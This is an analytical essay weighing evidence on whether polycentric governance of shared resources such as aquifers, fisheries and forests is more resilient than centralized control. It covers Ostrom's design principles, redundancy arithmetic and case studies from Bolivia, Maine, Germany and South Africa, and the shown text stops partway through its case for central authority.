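# Do polycentric regimes govern shared resources more resiliently than centralized ones? The evidence and its bearing on AI agents

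## Shared resources and the ways of governing them

A common-pool resource is one from which it is hard to exclude users and from which each unit taken leaves less for others. Aquifers, fish stocks, forests, pastures and irrigation canals are the usual examples. Anyone with land above an aquifer can drill a well, and whatever that well draws leaves less for the neighbors. National defense is also hard to withhold from anyone, but one more resident does not use it up. Bread is used up when someone eats it, but a shopkeeper can withhold it from people who don't pay.

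Scholars have long argued over who should make the rules for shared resources. Some favor one central authority, some favor the users themselves, and some favor polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities deal with one another. Many supporters of polycentric governance say it makes both the resource and its governance more resilient, meaning better able to absorb a shock, such as a drought, and keep or regain their main functions.

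### Ten wells and one aquifer

Suppose ten farms draw from the same aquifer, each through its own well, and one extra day of pumping earns a farmer $50. It also lowers the water table a little, which raises the total cost of pumping by $80, or $8 per farm. The farmer who pumps the extra day gains $42, but the other nine lose $72 between them, so the ten farms together are $30 worse off.

Every farmer faces the same calculation, whatever the others do. If all ten pump the extra day, each earns $50, bears $80 in added costs and ends up $30 poorer than if everyone had held back. A farmer who then stops alone loses another $42. In general, if one user's extra pumping earns that user *b* and costs all *n* users a combined *C*, it benefits the individual whenever *b* is more than *C*/*n* and harms the group whenever *b* is less than *C*. With ten farms and a total cost of $80, both are true for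 any gain between $8 and $80. With a hundred farms sharing the same total cost, the lower limit falls to 80 cents.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that herdsmen will overgraze a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so each herdsman keeps adding animals. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin wrote. Hardin proposed private property for resources that people can fence. For air and water, which they cannot readily fence, Hardin proposed coercive laws or taxes, provided that most of the people affected agreed to them. In a later encyclopedia entry for Econlib, an online economics library, Hardin limited the claim of ruin to an "unmanaged commons".

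Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, replied that users can change the rules they start with. *A Role for Cooperatives in Managing and Governing Common Pool Resources* (Allen, 2013) recounts that she studied what fishers, herders and farmers actually did and found that they could organize to govern a commons themselves. The ten farmers can meet, agree on a limit, read one another's meters and fine anyone who exceeds it. Any fine above $42 that they reliably collect makes the extra day unprofitable. Ostrom did not claim that users always succeed. In laboratory experiments with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker, people who could not communicate overused a shared resource even more than standard theory predicts, and just letting them talk reduced the overuse. Hardin's arithmetic is sound for strangers who don't communicate, but it leaves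 out the rules that users can make when they do.

### Many centers that take account of one another

The idea of polycentric governance came out of the study of cities. Vincent Ostrom (Elinor's husband and collaborator), Tiebout and Warren (1961) wrote about American metropolitan areas, where towns, special districts and agencies overlapped in what critics called a "crazy-quilt pattern". Reformers wanted to merge them into larger units, ideally under one dominant center, sometimes called "Gargantua". The three scholars doubted that overlap had to mean disorder.

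Their definition is still the foundation of the field, according to *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023). It begins with "many centers of decision-making which are formally independent of each other". These centers function as a system to the extent that they also "take each other into account". They may do this by competing, by making contracts and cooperating, or by turning to a central body to resolve their conflicts. The three scholars held that one had to examine each case to find out whether a given set of governments does any of this.

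The example behind the theory was Lakewood, a housing development in Los Angeles County that the city of Long Beach proposed to annex in the 1950s. The residents expected annexation to bring higher property taxes and less say over their own affairs. According to Allen, they incorporated as a small city instead and bought large-scale services, including police and fire protection, from the county under contract. Lakewood became an independent center of government, and its contract with the county made it part of a larger system, which it would not have been if the two had ignored each other.

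In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom conceded that the 1961 paper had seriously neglected the general system of rules within which independent centers adjust to one another. Contracts, for example, bind only if some court will enforce them. He also defined a monocentric system as one in which a single office or decision structure holds the ultimate power to make, enforce and change the law. In a polycentric system, many bodies hold limited and fairly autonomous shares of that power. By this standard, an association that can fine the ten farmers is a center, as is a town that licenses wells or a court that rules on water rights. Deciding how long to run a pump is not enough to make each farmer a center.

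In polycentric governance, several formally independent decision centers with overlapping authority take account of one another under some shared rules. It comes in degrees. Vincent Ostrom allowed that a mostly monocentric system can contain polycentric elements, and vice versa.

Baldwin and colleagues report that some scholars count effective coordination as part of what "polycentric" means, while others treat it as a result that may or may not follow. If only well-coordinated systems qualify, every failure is classed as something else, and no evidence could count against polycentric governance. It is safer to identify coordination by what the centers do, such as sharing data, signing contracts or taking disputes to court, and to assess separately what happened to the water.

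### Two questions that sort the regimes

Political boundaries rarely follow the edge of an aquifer, so suppose the ten farms lie in three towns. The main ways of governing the aquifer differ on two questions.

| | Is it coordinated? Yes | Is it coordinated? No |
|---|---|---|
| **Is authority dispersed? Yes** | Polycentric: each town sets its own well rules, but the three share meter readings and take disputes to a common court. | Fragmented: each town licenses wells as if the other two did not exist. |
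| **Is authority dispersed? No** | Centralized: one state agency caps pumping for the whole aquifer, and its district offices enforce the cap. | Centralized on paper: one state agency holds all the powers, but nobody enforces its rules. |

The top row matters most here because both of its cells look the same on a map of jurisdictions. Heikkila, Villamayor-Tomas and Garrick (2018), in *Bringing Polycentric Systems into Focus for Environmental Governance*, distinguish polycentric from fragmented systems by how much the authorities interact. Blomquist and Schröder, in *Seeing Polycentrically*, place a working polycentric arrangement and an uncoordinated "mess" at two ends of a spectrum, with real cases in between. A region can also sit at different points for different resources. Heikkila and colleagues illustrate this with a region where the water authorities coordinate but the coastal fishery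 authorities do not, though the fishery may come to coordinate with the water system over time. Either label therefore describes the governance of one resource at one time, not of a whole country.

The bottom right cell is no mere curiosity. Andersson and Ostrom (2007), in *An Analytical Agenda for the Study of Decentralized Resource Regimes*, describe the Bolivian municipality of San Rafael before 1996, where the central government was in charge of enforcing the forest rules and was virtually absent. Illegal loggers sometimes exchanged gunfire over valuable timber. (Here the Ostrom is Elinor.)

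Three other terms have no cell of their own because they answer different questions. Community management describes who makes the rules, namely the users of a local resource, who also enforce them. For example, a village assembly might decide who may cut wood in a forest, pay a guard and fine offenders. The villagers may manage the forest very well, but the assembly has no second authority to compete with, contract with or take to court, so the village is a small monocentric regime for that forest.

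The village becomes part of a polycentric system when other bodies with their own authority share in governing the forest, or the larger landscape around it, and deal with the assembly. *Practicing Polycentric Governance* (Bruns, 2018) describes an example from Rajasthan, India, where the nonprofit Foundation for Ecological Security helps small settlements set up inclusive bodies to manage land and water. These bodies work alongside sub-district assemblies, districts, and state forest and water agencies. Federations and other forums let communities that share ponds, aquifers and grazing land exchange information and resolve conflicts.

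In co-management, resource users and a government agency share rule-making and enforcement. Bruns counts it as a form of polycentric governance. It can be one, with the users' body and the agency as its two centers, but that depends largely on whether the users' body can refuse the agency. If the agency can overrule it at will, the arrangement is closer to centralized governance with consultation.

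### What a decentralization decree can leave out

Decentralization is the transfer of powers from a central government to lower levels. A government can decentralize a great deal without creating independent centers. It can presumably take back the authority it hands out, which is why Allen calls polycentric systems "un-centralized" and distinguishes them from decentralized ones.

By 2003 the World Resources Institute, a research organization, had identified 60 countries in which decentralization was an important part of natural resource policy. Andersson and Ostrom reviewed studies of such reforms and found that central governments rarely give local authorities enough power or support. Some central governments have used a decentralization law to extend their own control, or to give local governments a costly duty without the means to carry it out.

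Even a genuine transfer of power settles only the first of the two questions. Bolivia decentralized part of its forest policy in 1996. In San Rafael, the mayor used the new powers to create a municipal forest reserve of 220,000 hectares, draw up management plans that took account of landowners' concerns, and set up a monitoring system. A leader of a formerly illegal logging group went into legitimate business. In Samaipata, about 200 miles away, the municipal government also gained power and money, but its officials had close ties to the tourism industry. They spent on the town and neglected the rural poor. The same reform cannot by itself explain both outcomes, although two anecdotes are weak evidence of the average effect of decentralization.

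Andersson and Ostrom looked for the explanation in the relations between levels of government. Six organizations shared the mandate to govern Bolivia's forestry sector, and none had the legal powers or the staff and equipment to do it alone. The reform divided authority among them but did not set up a way to coordinate. Andersson had earlier compared 32 Bolivian municipalities and found that those with closer connections among community, municipal and national actors tended to have better ratings from forest users and more formal property rights for formerly marginalized users. This is only an association, and neither measure records the condition of the forest. A second comparison used satellite images of 30 municipal territories to measure deforestation. Unauthorized deforestation tended to be slower where the local system performed well, but total deforestation was not slower.

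From a polycentric perspective, researchers should study the whole local governance system, of which the town hall is one part. Andersson and Ostrom explicitly assumed that the best results come where bodies at one level can offset the failings of another, as when a higher court restrains a local elite or a village supplies knowledge that a ministry lacks. They complained that most studies examined one country or region at one point in time, which makes it hard to isolate the effects of decentralization. They proposed comparing Guatemala, which had given its municipalities wide powers over forests, with Bolivia, which had given narrower ones, and Peru, which had given none. They predicted that Guatemala might have the most effective municipal forestry programs but also the most entrenched local elites.

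### The eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom's best-known findings concern communities of users. She compared resource regimes that had lasted a long time with others that had failed, and gave up looking for specific rules that worked everywhere, because the rules varied too much from place to place. What the lasting regimes had in common was more general, and in 1990 she set it out as eight design principles. In plain terms, and with some later refinements:

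1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the users and the resource are users themselves or answer to users.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
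7. The government recognizes the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, several nested tiers of organization govern it.

Only the eighth principle concerns polycentricity directly, and Baldwin and colleagues identify it as the link. The first six could hold in a village with no outside ties. The seventh involves a government but requires only that it leave the users free to organize. Nested tiers alone don't meet the 1961 definition of polycentricity, since an army has them too. They become polycentric when the lower tiers can decide some things that the upper ones may not simply undo.

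### Whose success is it?

The principles have a good deal of support. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás analyzed over 100 studies that had assessed them, and two-thirds confirmed that robust systems show most of the principles and that failures do not. Because robust systems need to show only most of the principles, a village with seven of the eight could still count as a confirming case. Support for the set as a whole is therefore mainly support for a certain kind of community management.

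Self-governance by a single community is often treated as polycentric governance. *Polycentric Governance as a Practical Strategy for Balanced Policing* says that scholars discussing the usefulness of polycentricity usually focus on small-scale, community-based resource systems. The research center SESYNC describes polycentric governance as multiple stakeholders collaborating to govern a common-pool resource, which would also fit our single village if its households sometimes disagreed. Similarly, according to Andersson and Ostrom, some analysts in the policy debates of the 1980s and 1990s took studies of successful local user groups as a reason to turn over all governance responsibilities to local users, although local groups on their own may struggle to regulate their part of a resource much larger than their territory.

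If fifty careful studies found that villagers protect their forests better than a ministry does, that would be strong evidence for community management over central control. It would not show whether those villages would do better still if they were linked to a federation, a district council and a court, or whether the added meetings would cancel out the gains. To learn that, researchers would have to compare linked villages with similar unlinked ones, or several coordinating authorities with a single authority over the same kind of resource. Likewise, it would not be evidence against polycentric governance if a village with no other authority involved ruined its forest, or if a town hall misused powers that a ministry had delegated to it.

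## The case for polycentric governance

Good rules for a shared resource are hard to find. Elinor Ostrom's *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* reports that field studies have found 27 types of rules about who may use one, and over 100 types about when, where, how and how much each user may take. Communities combine these rules in so many ways that nobody can work out in advance which combination suits a given fishery, so every change of rules is an experiment, and some will fail.

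Ostrom concluded that the users of a small resource are often better placed than a distant authority to experiment with rules for managing it. But on their own, they may end up under a local tyrant, lack scientific knowledge, fight with their neighbors or face a resource too large to control. Supporters of polycentric governance want to keep local rule-making and add other authorities that can deal with these problems.

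### Rules that fit the place

Elinor Ostrom (1999) pointed out that fishers know where fish breed and soon notice when the size or mix of their catch changes. Because they also bear the burden of monitoring, they tend to choose rules that make violations obvious. Lobster fishers in Maine belong to "harbor gangs" of people who fish from the same harbor, and a gang's members may set traps only in its own territory. Anyone who puts a trap in the wrong place may find a rope tied to it as a warning. The next time, the other fishers will probably destroy the trap. In the 1990s the state needed only about six patrol officers on the water for 6,800 lobster fishers.

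No single harbor can protect the breeding stock along the whole coast, so the state of Maine sets minimum and maximum sizes for lobsters and bans the capture of egg-bearing females. It did not limit the number of fishers, because the harbor gangs already did so.

In *Governing Complexity*, Carlisle and Gruby (2018) explain the reasoning behind this division of labor. Many natural systems consist of parts that run largely on their own but still affect one another, so governance that fits them well requires rule-makers for each part and others for the whole. Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues gave the example of Pasadena, which suffered from smog but did not cover enough territory to control its causes.

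A higher authority can also make it less risky for local groups to limit their own use of a resource. In the mid-1970s a court confirmed the right of Indian tribes in Washington State to half the salmon passing through their usual fishing areas, and the state began to manage the fishery jointly with 21 tribes. Ostrom argued that the state's involvement made it safe for each group to conserve fish, because each knew the others were following the same practices.

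### Experiments in parallel

When a single authority changes a rule, the change applies everywhere at once. If a fishery's catch then falls, officials have no similar fishery under the old rule to compare it with, and they may not know whether the rule or the weather caused the drop. Suppose three valleys, each with its own aquifer, try different limits on pumping. After a few dry summers, local officials can compare water levels, and the two valleys with worse results can adopt the third's limit.

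Groups need some contact to copy one another's rules. Ostrom described how migrants bring rules from their old homes, how trade lets people see whether their neighbors are doing better, and how associations of local bodies can spread this information. Groups with no such contact have to learn everything by their own trial and error. People also learn little from an experiment if the rules change again too soon, and they may keep a rule long after conditions have changed if tradition is too strong.

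Copying also reduces the variety that makes it useful. Carlisle and Gruby note that polycentric governance doesn't prevent all the centers from settling on the same policy. Once all three valleys have adopted the rule that looks best, any hidden flaw in it affects them all.

### Redundancy, with numbers

Elinor Ostrom asked readers to imagine a coast with separate inshore fisheries, where one policy change in ten fails. If a single agency governs the coast, one change in ten fails everywhere. If three independent authorities each govern a stretch, the chance that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

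The average amount of failure does not change, because each stretch still has a one-in-ten chance of a bad policy. The chance that at least one of the three has a bad policy is about 27%, so partial losses are more frequent, but the risk of losing everything is smaller. This is an improvement if fish from a healthy stretch can restock a ruined one, or if fishers in the ruined stretch can adopt the rules that worked next door.

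Backup bodies can make a shared resource less likely to go unprotected. Suppose that five bodies each have the power to protect the same aquifer in a drought, that only one of them needs to act, and that each fails to do so with probability 0.2. If their failures are independent, all five fail with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about once in 3,000 droughts, compared with once in five for a single body.

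Suppose all five rely on the same estimate of how much water is left, and in one drought in ten the estimate is so wrong that they all fail. If each body's overall failure rate is still 0.2, each must fail for reasons of its own in one-ninth of the other droughts, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The probability that all five fail is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵, or about 0.10. This is more than 300 times the earlier figure, although no single body has become less reliable.

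| Probability of the common cause | Each body's failure rate in other droughts | Probability that all five fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.00032 |
| 0.01 | 0.192 | 0.0103 |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.1000 |

Even a 1% chance of a common cause makes total failure about 32 times as likely as under full independence. Adding more bodies does not help much, because the probability of total failure can never drop below that of the common cause. Five bodies that share a budget, a data source or a copied rule may therefore offer far less protection than five independent ones. Even in the worst row of the table, though, a single body fails twice as often as all five together.

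The bodies must also be able to replace one another. If one measures the water, another issues licenses, a third enforces them and so on, the aquifer is safe only when all five do their jobs, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Bolivia's six forestry organizations were closer to this situation than to being interchangeable, since none of them could do the job alone.

In *Coping With Turbulence and Safeguarding Against Authoritarianism*, Behnke (2024) distinguishes four kinds of redundancy: duplicates within a system, backups outside it, parts that can take over one another's functions, and parts that check one another's work. She considers the ability to take over functions the most robust and efficient kind. For example, moving staff to an overloaded office is cheaper than keeping spare staff for every emergency.

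In the late 1920s, Maine's lobster stocks were very low and many harbors had trouble getting fishers to comply with the rules. The state backed up local enforcement, in part by threatening to close the fishery. By the late 1930s, according to Ostrom, compliance had largely recovered and the stocks had rebounded. This fits the argument, but one recovery cannot show how much the state contributed.

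### Several ways to contest a decision

Carlisle and Gruby cite the argument that special interests find it harder to capture several levels of government than one. Suppose a few large landowners control the town council that licenses wells. If the council is the only authority, small farmers can only submit or leave. In a polycentric system, they might sue, appeal to the state or set up their own association.

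According to McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, the moral basis of polycentric governance is that any group with a common problem should have easy access to several means of addressing it, and so should any group that its actions might harm. By that standard, an agreement among the ten farmers isn't enough if it dries up a village downstream.

More authorities can also make it harder to know whom to blame. Carlisle and Gruby describe Lieberman's study of infectious disease control in South Africa's Eastern Cape, where several bodies had the same or similar tasks. Citizens struggled to hold any of them responsible, and each body had an incentive to leave the work to the others. This matters for the redundancy argument, because bodies that do less when they count on one another do not fail independently.

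Access can also be unequal, because powerful interests can dominate the forums where authorities meet, and lawsuits are slow and expensive. Carlisle and Gruby therefore favor having several ways to resolve disputes, including mediation and arbitration. Taking every dispute to a higher government would also tend to move control upward and leave local bodies less room to find their own solutions.

### Carlisle and Gruby's model

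Carlisle and Gruby combined these arguments in a model of a "functional" polycentric system, one that can deliver three benefits scholars often attribute to such systems. These are adaptive capacity (the ability to change rules as conditions change), rules that fit the resource and its users, and protection through redundancy.

The model has two attributes that define a polycentric system and seven enabling conditions that help the system deliver the benefits. The table shows which benefits each attribute and condition most directly supports.

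| | Adaptive capacity | Fit | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attribute 1: several overlapping decision centers with some autonomy** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The centers use different rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centers exist at different levels and across political boundaries | | Yes | Yes |
| The centers' authority covers the full extent of the problem | | Yes | |
| **Attribute 2: the centers take account of one another through cooperation, competition, conflict and conflict resolution** | Yes | Yes | |
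| General rules and norms apply to all of them | Yes | | |
| The centers have links or forums for deliberation and learning | Yes | Yes | |
| People can hold decision-makers to account | Yes | | |
| There are various formal and informal ways to resolve conflicts | Yes | | |

All the conditions under the second attribute support adaptive capacity, because centers that ignore one another cannot learn from one another, but none directly supports redundancy. On this model, even a fragmented system could have some protection against total failure, so redundancy alone is a weak reason to prefer polycentric governance to fragmentation. The case for coordination must rest mainly on learning and fit, although a backup body also needs to know when another has failed.

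The model does not require failures to be independent. Different rules make it less likely that all the centers will make the same mistake, but they do not reduce the risk from a shared drought or a shared funder.

Carlisle and Gruby drew the conditions from existing scholarship and could not say which are necessary and which only help. Carlisle then used the model to study small-scale fishing on Palau's Northern Reef, where governance had changed from community-based to polycentric. The new system did not fully achieve the expected benefits. He attributed this partly to weaknesses in its institutions and partly to local conditions and the way it had become polycentric.

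### Germany's pandemic year

Behnke examined how Germany's polycentric system behaved during the pandemic. The 16 states, or Länder, had considerable power over restrictions. Their heads of government coordinated through the Minister-Presidents' Conference, an informal body that dates from 1954 and has no power to bind its members. It normally met four times a year, but from March 2020 it met about every two weeks, with the federal chancellor, Angela Merkel, taking the lead.

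Behnke expected that if governance was polycentric, the states would follow a common plan with local variations, converge over time on measures that worked, and resist attempts by the central government to take over their powers. She compared the conference's 111 resolutions from March 2020 to March 2021 with the orders each state then issued. The states adopted the resolutions in full in 79% of cases, adopted them in part in 10%, went further in 4%, and ignored them in 7%. This is good evidence that independent governments can coordinate under pressure without adopting identical policies.

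The evidence of learning is weaker. Behnke also scored the strictness of each state's measures from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the scores, which measures how far the states differed, fell from around 6 in the first lockdown to around 5 in the second. Such a small change could reflect common political pressure as easily as learning, and the scores do not show whether the measures worked.

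The record on central control is mixed. The states fully adopted only a third of the resolutions on curfews and ignored 45% of them, which Behnke reads as a defense of their citizens' liberties. But in April 2021 the states agreed to a federal law that tied restrictions automatically to infection rates, after severe conflict between the chancellor and several state leaders. Behnke thinks some leaders, who faced elections, probably wanted to pass responsibility for unpopular measures to the central government. The law stayed in force for three months.

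Behnke concludes that decentralized and flexible action fosters resilience, but her German data cannot establish that because she did not compare Germany with a centralized country or relate the measures to deaths, jobs or public trust. She argues that nobody can measure a system's resilience directly, so she studies "resilience resources" such as diversity, redundancy and polycentricity. Treating these resources as signs of resilience already assumes that they produce it.

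### What its supporters do not claim

None of these scholars claims that adding more centers always improves governance. Elinor Ostrom wrote that polycentric systems are not guaranteed to find the best rules, and she expected every governance system to fall short of the optimum. Carlisle and Gruby observe that polycentric arrangements are probably already common in much of the world while natural resources continue to decline, which suggests that many of these arrangements work poorly. According to *Principle 7* (2015), a book chapter that recommends promoting polycentric governance, studies up to then were useful for diagnosing particular systems but of little use for predicting when one would succeed.

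McGinnis argues that real polycentric systems always fall short of the ideal, and that they tend to do so in six ways: structural inequities, a bias toward small changes, high complexity, structural fissures, coordination failures and a lack of clarity about values. He still expects that, more often than people might think, their benefits will outweigh the greater effort of organizing them and their weaker accountability.

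McGinnis also doubts that such systems sustain themselves. In *PG sustainability and distributed stewardship*, a talk on his current research, he says that scholars have relied too much on the idea that order emerges automatically, and that they should study how participants' own actions strengthen or undermine the system over the long term. For example, a town that defies the common court when a ruling hurts it weakens the court for everyone, much as each of the ten farmers lowered the shared water table.

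### What would count against it

A commentator at UC Davis calls polycentric governance "a concept without a theory" and asks how it could be better than centralized control if adding new venues can harm the system. The mechanisms above at least imply results that researchers could look for. The argument from fit would be much weaker if local bodies mostly copied a standard set of rules regardless of local conditions. So would the argument from experiments if failed rules lasted as long under many authorities as under one, or if successful rules spread no faster.

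Redundancy would add little resilience if the authorities tended to fail in the same droughts, or if the backups rarely stepped in. The argument about contesting decisions would be weaker if people harmed by a decision seldom got it changed, or if only the rich and well organized did.

The most direct evidence against the overall claim would come from comparing similar resources that suffer similar shocks. If well-coordinated polycentric systems lost as much water, forest or fish as centralized ones and recovered no faster, the claim would be wrong for those conditions. It would also be weaker if polycentric systems regularly broke up or handed their powers to the center in a crisis. Supporters could always answer that some enabling condition was missing, since Carlisle and Gruby say that no real system has all of them in full. To rule out that defense, researchers would have to record, before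 looking at the results, which conditions were present.

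## The case for central authority

In the text that the Schumacher Center for a New Economics publishes, Elinor Ostrom limits her argument for parallel experiments to fisheries that are "relatively separable", so that a bad rule on one stretch of coast does little harm to the next. Many shared resources aren't separable in this way. The modern case for central authority starts with those resources, and it doesn't require officials to know more about fish than fishers do.

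The political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2014) argues that the main purpose of government is to create the legitimate coercion people need to supply "free access goods", such as a stable climate, and that the need for these goods has grown exponentially in the last hundred years. According to Political Science Now's *Why do we need government*, duty and solidarity often lead people to contribute to such goods, but large and fairly anonymous societies usually need state coercion as well. A harbor gang can destroy an intruder's traps, but it has no similar way to punish a factory 200 miles upriver.

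### A hundred towns and one lake

Suppose 100 towns surround a lake, and each town licenses its own fish farms. Each year, each town has a 1% chance, independently of the others, of licensing a farm that lets a disease escape into the lake. The chance that no town makes this mistake in a given year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that the disease gets into the lake that year is about 63%.

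Suppose instead that each town has its own pond. On average, one town in the hundred still makes the mistake each year, but it damages only its own pond. The table compares both situations with a single authority that makes one licensing decision for all 100 towns and has the same 1% chance of getting it wrong.

| | Chance that all 100 towns suffer | Average number of towns that suffer |
|---|---|---|
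| One authority, ponds or lake | 1% | 1 |
| 100 independent towns, separate ponds | Practically zero | 1 |
| 100 independent towns, one lake | 63% | 63 |

As with Ostrom's separate fisheries, dividing authority over the ponds almost eliminates the risk of total loss without changing the average damage. When the towns share one lake, dividing authority makes both the risk of total loss and the average damage 63 times as high. To bring the lake's risk back down to 1%, each town would have to reduce its chance of a mistake to about one in 10,000.

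The comparison overstates the central authority's advantage, partly because it assumes that the towns err independently. If all 100 towns use the same license conditions, and therefore err together or not at all, the lake's risk is 1% again. Common causes of error reduce the risk here, although they make backup bodies less reliable. The comparison also assumes that everyone obeys the central rule. If a lake agency's rules cut each town's chance of causing an escape from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one escape is still about 10%.

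Advocates of polycentric governance reply that a central authority can make the same mistake everywhere at once. That argument is strong for the ponds but much weaker for the lake, where any town's mistake affects everyone anyway.

Elinor Ostrom and colleagues accepted in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999) that managing some resources, such as fresh water in an international basin, depends on international and national institutions as well as regional and local ones. They also observed that the global climate largely recovers from a broad range of human actions until those actions exceed some threshold. Trial and error is a poor way to govern such a resource, because people may not discover the threshold until they have crossed it.

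If the towns try to protect the lake by agreement, some may refuse to join. An agreement among 95 towns leaves the lake exposed to the other five, which may be the most careless. Baldwin and colleagues include such holdouts among the weaknesses that scholars associate with polycentric systems.

### Minimum standards

A standard that no town may undercut would bind those five as well. It would also remove the temptation for a town to use lax rules to attract fish farms from its stricter neighbors while everyone around the lake bears the risk. Maine's size limits for lobsters are such a standard.

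Some places may lack the means to meet a standard set by the central government. In South Africa, the national government develops health policy, but the money for health care goes to provincial departments. *Reconciling the science and policy divide* concludes that this system created and worsened inequities between provinces. In Limpopo, 58.5% of health professional posts were vacant and there were 20.7 public-sector doctors per 100,000 people, compared with 29% and 34.8 in the Western Cape. Limpopo is also far more rural and contributes less to the national economy, so these gaps can't be attributed to divided authority alone. Still, they suggest that a central government that wants every province to meet a minimum standard has to help pay for it.

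A uniform standard can also fit some places badly. A pumping limit that suits a deep aquifer may be far too loose for a shallow one, and local users may notice this years before the ministry does. Capture is another danger. The Wealth of the Commons' *Green Governance* calls it an "open secret" that industry lobbies have captured the legislative process in countries around the world. That is an assertion rather than a measurement, but if a lobby does win a weak national standard, it applies everywhere in the country. The damage is smaller if towns may set stricter rules, but then the central authority no longer makes all the binding rules, and the arrangement is partly polycentric.

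### One survey for ten harbors

Much of the cost of science does not depend on how many people use the results. Suppose ten communities fish the same stock and a reliable survey of it costs $2 million. If each community commissions its own, they spend $20 million to learn roughly the same thing. More likely, none of them can afford a survey and they all guess. One agency can do the survey once, with one method, and give everyone the results.

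This is a good argument for centralizing the survey, but not necessarily the fishing rules or the patrols. When Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied policing in American metropolitan areas in the 1970s, they found no case in which a large centralized department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighborhoods. Yet metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few producers ran services such as radio communication and crime laboratories. Fisheries may differ from police forces, but the studies show that economies of scale can vary a great deal between tasks within one service.

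If a single survey overestimates the stock, all ten harbors overfish. An agency can reduce that risk by publishing its data and letting outsiders check its methods, which costs much less than running ten surveys.

### Speed in an emergency

Delay does the most harm when damage compounds. If the number of infections doubles every three days, a government that spends six days negotiating with its regions will face four times as many cases when it acts as when it started.

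*Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) examines how quickly up to 31 European countries closed schools and imposed national lockdowns before April 2020. It measures speed mainly by the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases a country had when it acted. Countries with more powerful regions tended to have more cases by then, even after adjustment for population size.

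They had expected this because national and regional leaders need time to reach compromises. They had also expected coalition governments, minority governments and second chambers of parliament to cause delays, but found no significant association with any of them. The number of parties that must agree therefore does not fully explain the delays, although the researchers suggest that governments may have sidelined their parliaments. More surprisingly, more effective governments tended to close schools later in the outbreak. An increase of one standard deviation in government effectiveness was associated with almost three times as many cases at the time of closure. Toshkov and colleagues describe all these results as associations rather than causes.

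A later comparison of 80 countries adds little to the case for central authority. *Policy performance in crisis* (Shafi and Mallinson, 2025) reports that countries with more regional authority had more COVID-19 cases and deaths in 2020, but its outcome figures may be totals rather than rates. It lists 351 American deaths per thousand people, which would be more than a third of the population. The country's total for the year was close to 351 thousand. The models adjust for population density and age but not for population size, so if the outcomes are totals, the finding may largely reflect the fact that very large countries such as the United States, Brazil and India are federal.

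Concentrated power does not guarantee speed either. *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns* reports that democracies locked down faster than autocracies across 188 countries. However, the paper compares types of regime rather than degrees of centralization, and a democracy can be highly centralized.

Behnke concedes that some evidence shows centralized systems react faster in crises. But she argues that contingency plans prepare officials only for situations they already know, and that concentrating power in an emergency risks a slide toward authoritarian rule. Parliaments and regional governments that keep their own powers can resist that slide.

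For natural resources, the value of speed depends on the type of shock. An oil spill requires decisions within hours. A drought usually develops over months, which gives authorities more time to negotiate but also more time to put off a decision.

### Who is responsible?

When one agency governs a resource, people know whom to blame if the resource declines. The best-known evidence that polycentric governance obscures responsibility comes from public health. In *The perils of polycentric governance of infectious disease in South Africa*, Lieberman (2011) studied the response to HIV/AIDS and other infectious diseases in the Eastern Cape. He surveyed local councilors, added a question to a national survey of South African adults, and conducted structured interviews in four municipalities with people including clinic administrators, party leaders, traditional healers and representatives of large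 businesses.

Lieberman found obstacles to effective services as well as the gaps in accountability that Carlisle and Gruby cite. In his own summary, *How should infectious disease be governed to promote efficacy and accountability?*, he reports that South Africans overwhelmingly held the national government primarily responsible for addressing HIV/AIDS, although provincial governments had the lead in health. Voters angry about a badly run clinic could therefore easily punish the wrong government. Fewer than 20% of Eastern Cape residents considered foreign donors and civil society groups appropriate authorities, although both played very large roles.

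The interviews showed how divided authority affected daily work. Some areas had both municipal and provincial local clinics, which duplicated some services and fought over money because the provincial clinics generally had more. Municipalities found it difficult to hire long-term staff because their programs ran on funds from higher levels of government. Nonprofit organizations complained about losing time to donor paperwork. Lieberman concludes that "coordination" is a goal, not a tool officials can use, and that rival organizations are unlikely to achieve it without strong incentives and enforceable sanctions.

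Lieberman's study describes these problems well, but it cannot show that a central authority would have done better. It was exploratory, covered one province, and did not compare the Eastern Cape with a similar place under central control. Lieberman says that it does not identify the best structure even for South Africa. He also describes a system with no clear hierarchy or way to enforce commitments. If the authorities did not coordinate effectively, the Eastern Cape was closer to fragmented governance than to the polycentric ideal. Disease control is also not a common-pool resource, although overlapping agencies could confuse voters in much the same way when the resource is a forest.

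*Comparative health systems research in a context of HIV/AIDS* also suggests that coordination matters. It describes the coordination of donors and nonprofits in South Africa as "somewhat chaotic", whereas Tanzania and Zambia had long experience with foreign aid and ways of managing it before the money for HIV/AIDS arrived. Many organizations were active in all three countries, so their number alone does not explain the difference.

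South Africa also shows the danger of central authority. In the early 2000s, President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and the national government delayed antiretroviral treatment in public hospitals. The Western Cape had already begun giving the drugs to pregnant women on its own initiative. Voters knew who was responsible for the national policy, but knowing this did not change the policy quickly.

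### What the state supplies to self-governance

Some of the best evidence for the state comes from Elinor Ostrom's own cases. Mansbridge (2014), in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, argues that Ostrom never considered state action incompatible with local knowledge and organization. In Mansbridge's reading, local groups often need higher levels of government to make their negotiations work, and the state can help in four ways.

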